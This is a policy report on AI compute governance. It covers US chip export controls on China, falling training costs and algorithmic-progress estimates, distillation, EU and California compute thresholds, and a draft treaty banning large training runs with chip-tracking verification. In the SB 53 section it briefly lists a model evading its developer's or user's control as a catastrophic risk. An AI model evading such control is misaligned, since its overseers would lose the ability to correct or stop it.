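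Even so, Chinese models are not far behind. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated from its index of model capabilities that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Comparing individual models can give a different figure, as when IAPS writes that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 in late 2024, about 21 months after GPT-4's release. But that comparison dates one company's model rather than the first Chinese model to reach that level, so it probably overstates the national gap. Leading Chinese models are also mostly open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, so part of the measured gap may reflect which companies publish their weights.

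A seven-month gap is smaller than the difference in computing power might suggest. If a developer has 1/r of its rival's compute, and both multiply theirs by g each year, the developer reaches any given amount

log r ÷ log g years

after its rival. With r at about 7, the ratio between the American and Chinese shares of AI computing, the delay is about 21 months if compute triples each year and 14 months if it grows fivefold. The formula treats compute as the only thing that matters and assumes that a country's total represents what its best laboratory can use.

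Neither assumption holds very well. A follower can learn from the leader's published work, and a laboratory can concentrate scarce chips on training while turning away customers. Epoch AI also assigns chips to countries by location, so its figure for China leaves out chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. Chan told a House committee that limited computing power and capital have led Chinese companies to focus on efficient models and on getting people to use them.

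The chip shortage may have affected sales more than test results. China's six leading AI companies bring in about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But Chinese companies also charge much less, so the revenue gap isn't a direct measure of the shortage.

### What would have happened without controls

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese companies would have bought far more computing power without them. The H20 sales give an idea of how much more. Epoch AI values the H100s in one smuggling case at about $25,000 each before any resale markup. At that price, the $18 billion that Chinese buyers spent on H20s would have bought 720,000 H100s, which could do more than three times as much arithmetic as the H20s. Nvidia might not have been able to make that many extra H100s, though, and the H20's fast memory partly made up for its slower arithmetic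 in inference.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests that Huawei could not have filled the gap left by the controls. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, it found that the company would provide only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress examined a proposal to sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. It concluded that the sale would let Chinese laboratories build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. The sale would also leave fewer chips for other buyers if factories could not keep up with demand.

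Supporters of the controls who accept that they have leaked mostly want stricter enforcement. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) calls for government oversight of cloud computing because rented American capacity could give China the computing power it lacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets out the opposing case, that renting to Chinese companies lets Washington see what they are doing, preserves American cloud sales and allows Washington to cut off access later.

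Opponents argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. They say that without controls, Chinese developers would have kept buying Nvidia's chips and writing programs for Nvidia's software, and Huawei would have had fewer customers to pay for its next generation of chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* estimates that the controls cost the semiconductor industry hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which companies could have spent on research. It also blames the controls for China's retaliation over minerals and for blocking cooperation on AI safety, and cites DeepSeek's models as evidence that the controls failed.

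Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh, although other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to provide 86% of a $67 billion home market by 2030, as Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports.

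The self-sufficiency argument is stronger for the long run than for now. Huawei's output in 2026 depends on how much memory it can get, so extra customers can raise its prices and profits but cannot get many more chips made that year. Those profits may pay for more production later, but only if equipment controls fail to prevent that expansion. Someone who opposes limits on chip sales could therefore consistently support limits on chipmaking equipment and memory, which weaken Huawei without sending it customers.

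Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s also complicates the case against the controls. If Chinese officials limit imports even when Washington permits them, selling chips may do little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, which began well before October 2022. Opponents of the controls can reply that, by the time of the H200 decision, years of American restrictions had convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody can observe what Beijing would have decided without the restrictions.

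The chip controls have cost American companies money, but the losses have been bearable so far. Customers with headquarters in China still provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2026, according to the Observer. As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can find other buyers for most of the chips it withholds from China. The losses would become more serious if demand weakened or if Huawei began to compete in other countries.

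Another popular argument is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. IAPS accepts that the controls have pushed some companies to become more efficient, but points out that nobody treats having fewer chips as an advantage. Countries negotiate to import chips, and companies don't sell theirs to make their engineers more inventive. An efficient developer also benefits from more chips, because it can use the same methods to train a larger model.

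Data on model performance cannot settle the dispute while the amount of smuggling is so uncertain. If smugglers brought in only 290,000 H100-equivalents, Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier despite a severe shortage, which suggests that denying chips has limited effect on the best models. If smugglers brought in 1.6 million, the controls leaked so badly that the small gap is little evidence of what well-enforced controls would do. There is also hardly any earlier period to compare with, since the first rule came out less than two months before ChatGPT.

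The next year may provide better evidence. If the rule on rented capacity takes full effect, Beijing keeps the H200s out, and Chinese models then fall further behind, that would support the view that a shortage of computing power was holding them back. A competitive DeepSeek V5 trained mainly on Huawei's chips would be evidence against that view, if outsiders could confirm which chips DeepSeek had used.

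## How a given AI capability becomes cheaper and spreads

Chinese developers have kept within months of the American frontier partly because any given level of AI performance takes less and less computing power to reach. Training a program to label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and argue that cheaper training benefits everyone, including the companies already in front.

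### The access effect and the performance effect

In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware turns the money into f_h(i) operations, and the methods of the day turn those operations into a model with performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chipmakers keep improving hardware (f_h) and researchers keep improving algorithms (f_a), so a dollar buys more performance every year. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget, whether large or small, buys higher performance.

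Older AI capabilities can spread widely while only a few developers have the newest ones. Suppose a new ability appears once performance passes a certain level. The biggest spender reaches that level first, a mid-sized company follows some time later, and eventually a hobbyist does too. By then, the biggest spender has abilities that neither of the others can reach.

The basic model holds every budget constant, which understates the leaders' advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If better methods also triple the effectiveness of each unit of compute every year, the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer with a fixed budget benefits from the same tripling and can buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year as hardware gets cheaper, so its effective compute grows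 4.2-fold a year. After three years, the leaders' effective compute has grown about 3,400-fold and the fixed-budget developer's about 74-fold.

The value of that lead depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves performance, and followers catch up. In trading or litigation, a slight edge over an opponent can win most of the reward. The access effect therefore matters most for threshold uses of computing, such as a first nuclear weapon, and the performance effect for competitive ones, such as finding an enemy's missile launchers.

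### How fast the cost falls

If both kinds of progress run at steady rates, the cost of reaching a given capability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / (h × a)^t

where C₀ is the cost at the start, h is the yearly gain in hardware price-performance and a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The time for a thousandfold fall is log 1,000 ÷ log(h × a).

If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, doubling every two years, and methods do not improve (a = 1), the cost of a given capability takes about 20 years to fall a thousandfold. If methods also improve threefold a year, it takes a little under five. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The same result would cost $100,000 in about 2043 with hardware progress alone, or around 2028 with both.

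The photograph example gives a rough check on the formula. The cost fell from $1,000 to $5 in four years, a factor of about 3.8 a year. Researchers were halving the compute needed for that task roughly every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 for hardware gives 3.5, close to the observed rate.

By the same formula, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present capability after log 100 ÷ log(h × a) years, or about 3.2 years if a is 3. But the formula covers only the final training run, not salaries, failed experiments or data purchases, which can cost a great deal and may not get cheaper at the same rate.

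### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Hardware prices are fairly easy to track, so most of the uncertainty is in *a*. Published estimates run from about 3 to 60 per year, and they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who examined language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem before answering.

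Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score. They then assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

score = k × log F + b

The term b is the quality of a model's methods and data. Among frontier models it rose by about 0.297 a year, and k was about 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6, each year. The weakest part of this estimate is k, which comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two generations imply annual factors of 5 and 4, the third implies 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50.

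The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI development. The paper uses a simpler method, which takes a score on a widely used index of benchmarks, finds the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, and fits a line. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper's overall guess, which takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

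Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author, who led the *Rosetta Stone* work, cautions that this is a rough guess that might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it measures | a | Years to a thousandfold fall in cost (h = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.8 |
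| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models' benchmark scores, without models trained on a larger model's outputs | 6 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | Least compute to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 | 1.6 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. The *Rosetta Stone* study is designed to isolate improvements in the leaders' own methods. MIRI's figures measure how quickly followers catch up. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the result is possible, may have read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The speed of catching up is the right measure for studying how capabilities spread.

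It is also the noisier one. The compute needed to reach a given score falls by anything from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. One of the steepest declines begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released a model of similar ability that had probably taken far less compute. Grok 3 had used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, so the decline doesn't reflect a huge efficiency gain discovered that week. After a reader raised this objection, the author removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model. The median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44, which makes the median the safer figure.

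Newer models may also look more efficient than they are, because developers tune them to popular benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to inference. The prices customers pay suggest slower progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a finding that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and finds that the rates estimated from training and from inference agree.

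The older figure of 3 is also questionable, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, one critic calculated that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Still, the two sides of this dispute over method made fairly similar forecasts. The MIRI post predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. The reader who had attacked the method predicted a 13-fold fall, though he thought this would overstate true progress. For recent years, a roughly 10-fold annual fall in the compute needed to match an existing model therefore seems a reasonable guess, while 3-fold looks too low.

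GPT-4 was the first model in the data to pass a score of 20. On the line for that score, the computing power needed for training falls 8.6-fold a year from March 2023 to July 2025, or about 150-fold in all. One H100 would have needed more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4. After the 150-fold reduction, it would need about 14 years to train a model with the same score, so 14 H100s, which a small company can afford, could do it in one year. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

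### Gains that small developers miss

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that better methods don't help every developer equally, although a yearly rate implies that they do. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce it by training small language models with and without the main innovations of those years. The total came to less than 100-fold, even when they included other studies' estimates for the innovations they couldn't test.

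They think most of the remainder appears only in large training runs. The biggest single advance was replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which handles all the words of a passage together. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolation to a typical large training run of 2023 suggests that the switch to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that all the innovations together reduced it by a factor of 3,360.

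A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, whereas a 100-fold gain is only 1.5-fold a year, little better than hardware. The large-scale figure is shaky because none of the models in the experiments had more than 29 million weights. Epoch AI called the extrapolation in an earlier version of the study heroic. But the transformer's advantage did grow with size in the range the researchers tested.

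Most of the measured efficiency gain comes from comparing modern models with a design that frontier developers abandoned years ago. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large modern models whose efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but not at all against an ordinary transformer. A capability first reached last year with a transformer already includes that gain, so it won't necessarily get cheaper at the historical rate.

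MIRI's data still show steep falls, and they avoid this problem because practically every language model released after 2022 is a transformer. If the basic design hardly changed, the savings must have come from somewhere else, and Epoch AI suspects better data. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. The two designs look fairly similar, yet progress of 10-fold a year would make the newer model's methods a million times as efficient. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often machine-written text, and companies that supply training data have revenues of more than $1 billion. A small developer can use a published method for free but may have to pay for data of that quality.

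Past methods may also have favoured large budgets because the companies that developed them had large budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a long-term limit on compute might learn to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Chinese developers have had an incentive to do this since 2022. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the most important past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A developer with little compute might therefore be able to copy such an advance but not make one.

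Copying has become harder, too. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019, but disclosed almost none for GPT-4. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods available to everyone improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the whole period it covers, while developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. It concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) agrees that secrecy could slow small developers substantially, but argues that they will eventually catch up as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether.

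### Learning from another model's outputs

A developer can save much of the cost of training by using a stronger model as a teacher. In this technique, called distillation, the developer gives the teacher many questions or passages, records its responses and trains a smaller student model to reproduce them. A developer with the teacher's weights can also record the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. The student then learns more from each example than it would from a sentence from the web, because the probabilities show how plausible each alternative was as well as which word came next.

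An early student model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That figure doesn't include training BERT itself, which someone else had already done.

Distillation explains part of the gap between the estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled, because they wanted to measure what a developer could do with its own compute. MIRI included them, because a real follower will use whatever help it can get. But distillation alone brings a follower only up to the teacher's level, so someone still has to pay for each advance at the frontier.

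Distillation also weakens the effect of withholding chips. A developer that cannot import processors can still buy answers from a foreign model over the internet. Epoch AI finds it unsurprising that DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. A company can close suspicious accounts, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. But a company can hardly hide its model's answers from everyone, because paying customers want the same answers that a student model would learn from.

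### Released weights and home computers

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights, or steals unpublished ones, avoids the entire cost of training. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer who sells access over the internet rather than publishing the weights can charge for each use, watch for abuse and refuse customers.

The delay before a frontier capability becomes free to download is therefore roughly the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI's seven-month average lag for Chinese models is a fair proxy, since most of the leading ones are open-weight. The gap can be shorter in individual cases. In the data behind the MIRI post, xAI's closed model Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, was the first to pass a score of 65. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, passed it 82 days later, on 29 September. The true gap may have been longer, because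 the data leave out closed models whose training compute nobody has estimated, and one of those may have reached 65 before Grok 4.

Closed developers' best models are also similar in capability. Ho and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 points a year. That gap equals four to five months of progress, so a company that alone holds back a dangerous model may delay the danger by only a few months.

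Running a downloaded model requires enough memory to hold its weights. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 72 billion weights, which take up 36 gigabytes even at four bits each, so it needs a small server. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after the larger model. It took roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, and its 30 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a single gaming card. However, it reasons at length before it answers, so a full answer from it can cost more than one from the larger model.

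OpenAI has also released a model of this size, gpt-oss-20b. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3, the company's flagship model in 2020, but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and would not fit on any home computer's graphics card.

### Whether dangerous abilities follow the same curve

All these rates come from benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They may not hold for an ability such as designing a pathogen, so they are not a reliable basis for estimating when anyone could have it for $1,000.

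Nobody knows the starting point, C₀, for a dangerous ability until someone has trained a model that has it. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which improves smoothly, from its capabilities, which can appear abruptly and are hard to predict. C₀ may already be low for some abilities. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and similar specialised tools could help design biological weapons. Such tools never go through a stage in which only the richest companies can afford to train them.

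Small models may match large ones on tests without matching them at everything else. The *Rosetta Stone* study gives each model a single score that predicts most results well, but some models do much better or worse in particular fields than their score implies. A small model trained for a popular coding test, for example, may lack the obscure knowledge that a weapon maker would need.

As with nuclear weapons, cheap computing removes only one of the obstacles. For example, if a plot needed $1 million to train a model and $2 million for a laboratory, materials and staff, a thousandfold fall in the cost of training would reduce the total from $3 million to just over $2 million.

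In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and members with scientific training, and it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo. Nobody died, partly because the cult had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. A good adviser could have pointed out the mistake, so lack of expertise was a barrier, and a capable AI model might lower it. But the cult also had trouble with its spraying equipment, which advice alone would not have fixed.

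Attacks on computer networks follow the curve much more closely because they need little beyond computers. The cost of running the model is not a major obstacle. The MIRI post cites an experiment in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 per success. Harder attacks will cost more, but criminals can afford many times that amount.

The cost curve is a fair guide to when attackers will be able to afford a model that can break into networks. For biological weapons, a model is only one of several things they would need, and the date the curve gives is closer to the earliest they could afford one.

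### Using the delay

The largest developers reach a dangerous capability first, which gives them and their governments some time to prepare, so Pilz and colleagues don't conclude that its spread must end in disaster. Heim and Pilz call this preparation time the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. A company whose new model can break into software could use it to warn the government and repair the flaws the model finds. The performance effect helps, because the defender should still have the better model when attackers get theirs. Even if performance reaches a ceiling, the large company can run more copies than attackers can.

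The length of the critical period depends mainly on whether attackers can download published weights or must train their own model, and less on which estimate of a is right. A group that must train its own on a thousandth of the leader's budget waits between 1.6 and 4.8 years, depending on the estimate. A group that can download the weights of a comparable model waits perhaps three to seven months.

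The period may also start late. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a developer may not notice what its model can do until the public has the model, when most of the time to prepare has passed.

Events in 2017 suggest that a few months is too little time for a defence to spread, even when it is free. In March, Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting. Hackers who had stolen the agency's tool published it in April. In May, the WannaCry attack spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals. NotPetya, which used the same flaw among other methods, followed in June and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

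AI can speed up writing software fixes much more easily than installing them. A few months may be enough to fix a browser or phone that updates itself, or a cloud service that one company runs. Hospital scanners and power stations are likely to take longer, because their operators may have to test each change and wait for a scheduled shutdown.

Biological defences take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast, and most of the world's people waited longer for a dose. Pilz and colleagues add that a superior model may not help enough in biology, since even a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker one. Before the capability exists, governments can prepare defences that don't depend on knowing the agent, such as stockpiled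 masks, better ventilation and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If they wait for a warning from a laboratory, they will probably have too little time.

Delay therefore most helps defenders who already know how they would use the time. Developers can lengthen the delay by guarding their weights, testing models before release and publishing weights only for less capable models. Heim and Pilz also accept that governments may sometimes need to gain time by limiting irresponsible groups' access to compute. Such limits can slow a group that has to train its own model, but they are much less effective against one that has downloaded a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

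## Limiting computing power to control powerful AI systems

Limits on computing power do little to control models whose weights anyone can download, so attempts to use such limits to control powerful AI have concentrated on training. The European Union and California place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain size, but neither sets a maximum size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban large training runs worldwide.

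### Thresholds in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this as the risk that a highly capable model will significantly affect the EU market, through its reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, basic rights or society as a whole.

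The developer of such a model must test it (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity (Hogan Lovells, *The EU AI Act*, 2024). The Commission can also decide on its own to place a model in this category even if it falls below the threshold. The criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

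The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that some models above this figure may not qualify and some below it may, because the guidelines also consider "significant generality", a term they leave undefined. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

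California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that this count includes any later training the developer adds, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

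Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

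These rules depend heavily on developers' own reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and the American and British governments had no independent technical way to check a developer's compute figures. A 2023 US executive order, in force until January 2025, required reports from cloud companies with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

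### Estimating a training run

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in a language model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads during training. For each token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N per token and 6ND for the whole training run.

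DeepSeek published both numbers for DeepSeek-V3, its open-weight model of December 2024. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion weights for each of them:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues give a rounded figure of 3 × 10²⁴ operations for the run, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. GPT-4's training took about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one.

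The result depends on counting the right weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights in total but uses only a small part of them for any one token. Putting the total into the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the European threshold. The formula also leaves out failed runs, and a developer has to add the compute for later reinforcement learning separately.

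### Why compute is only a rough guide to danger

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can calculate training compute (6ND) in advance and know which rules will apply. This is the main advantage of a compute threshold and the reason lawmakers accept its faults.

A fixed threshold goes out of date, as the export limits of the 1990s did. The largest training runs are growing so fast that a threshold meant for a few leading models soon covers many more. Better methods also let smaller runs reach the same level of ability, so capable models can fall below the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. This would spare developers whose models are no longer remarkable, but it would also exempt models that can do what only the largest could when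 the EU wrote the law.

Both laws allow for revision. The Commission must amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and from 2027 a California department must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions.

Some dangerous models may fall far below both thresholds. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute set as the European threshold, and a model that learns from a stronger model's answers can gain abilities without much training compute of its own. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

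Errors in a computing-power threshold are tolerable when the threshold only decides who must test and report. If a harmless model falls above it, the developer has to spend some money and do some paperwork. Under a ban, the same error would deprive everyone of a useful model.

### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues accept that cost. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The main provisions of their draft are these:

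- **Training.** Countries would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to show its code and data to inspectors and wait for written approval from American and Chinese officials on the site.
- **Existing models.** Developers could go on using them but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- **Chips.** Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters.
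- **Chip production.** Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered facility, and factories that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
- **Research.** Countries would ban or monitor work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI and on better AI chips.

The table compares these limits with the thresholds already in law.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Where it applies | What follows |
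|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² | Draft treaty | Inspection and approval |
| Above 10²³ | Draft treaty, for further training of existing models | Ban |
| At least 10²³ | EU guidelines | The model may count as general-purpose |
| Above 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | Ban |
| Above 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Above 10²⁶ | California SB 53 | Published reports and, for large companies, a risk plan |

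Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the compute allowed under the proposed limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low on purpose, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and because methods will have improved by the time governments sign an agreement.

The cluster limit of 16 H100 chips was chosen to match the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Running 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed, the chips would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. A small group could secretly carry out a run that needed approval, but a banned one would be very slow.

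The plan needs its research limits because the cluster limit would quickly offer less protection if training methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, the cluster limit would have to fall just as fast to offer the same protection, going from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. If the compute needed fell to a tenth each year, this would take about 14 months. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

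They are also the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred matter most. Officials could interview these people and notice if many disappeared into a secret project. But millions of others know the basics of machine learning, and Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They cite as a precedent the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. Most of that information was inside government laboratories at the time, whereas researchers have already published much of what they know about AI.

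If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but note that precedents show only that states can take such steps, not that the steps work. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign such a treaty today, and suggest starting by exchanging information.

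### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Based on the power draw of Amazon's cluster, 100,000 H100s need about 125 megawatts, but 16 need only 20 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars. To find small clusters, officials would have to rely on sales records, compulsory registration and informers.

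Chip smuggling suggests how hard this would be, since Epoch AI's highest estimate for chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest. Chinese authorities had little reason to help find those chips, whereas under the treaty they would have promised to help. Even so, they might be tempted not to search hard for chips that their own armed forces wanted to hide, and American officials would face the same temptation.

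The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. But the treaty's governing council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Without a similar rule, the United States and China would depend mainly on their own spies to find each other's hidden chips.

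### Checking what the chips are doing

At registered sites, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from banned training. With current methods, training a model requires far more communication between chips than running one does. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would let them answer users' questions but make training a large model impractical.

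Inspectors could also rerun some of the operator's work. The operator would declare its jobs and keep intermediate results, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces to see whether the results matched. If an operator had falsified 1% of the pieces, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified piece (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This method can expose false statements about registered chips but can't reveal hidden chips.

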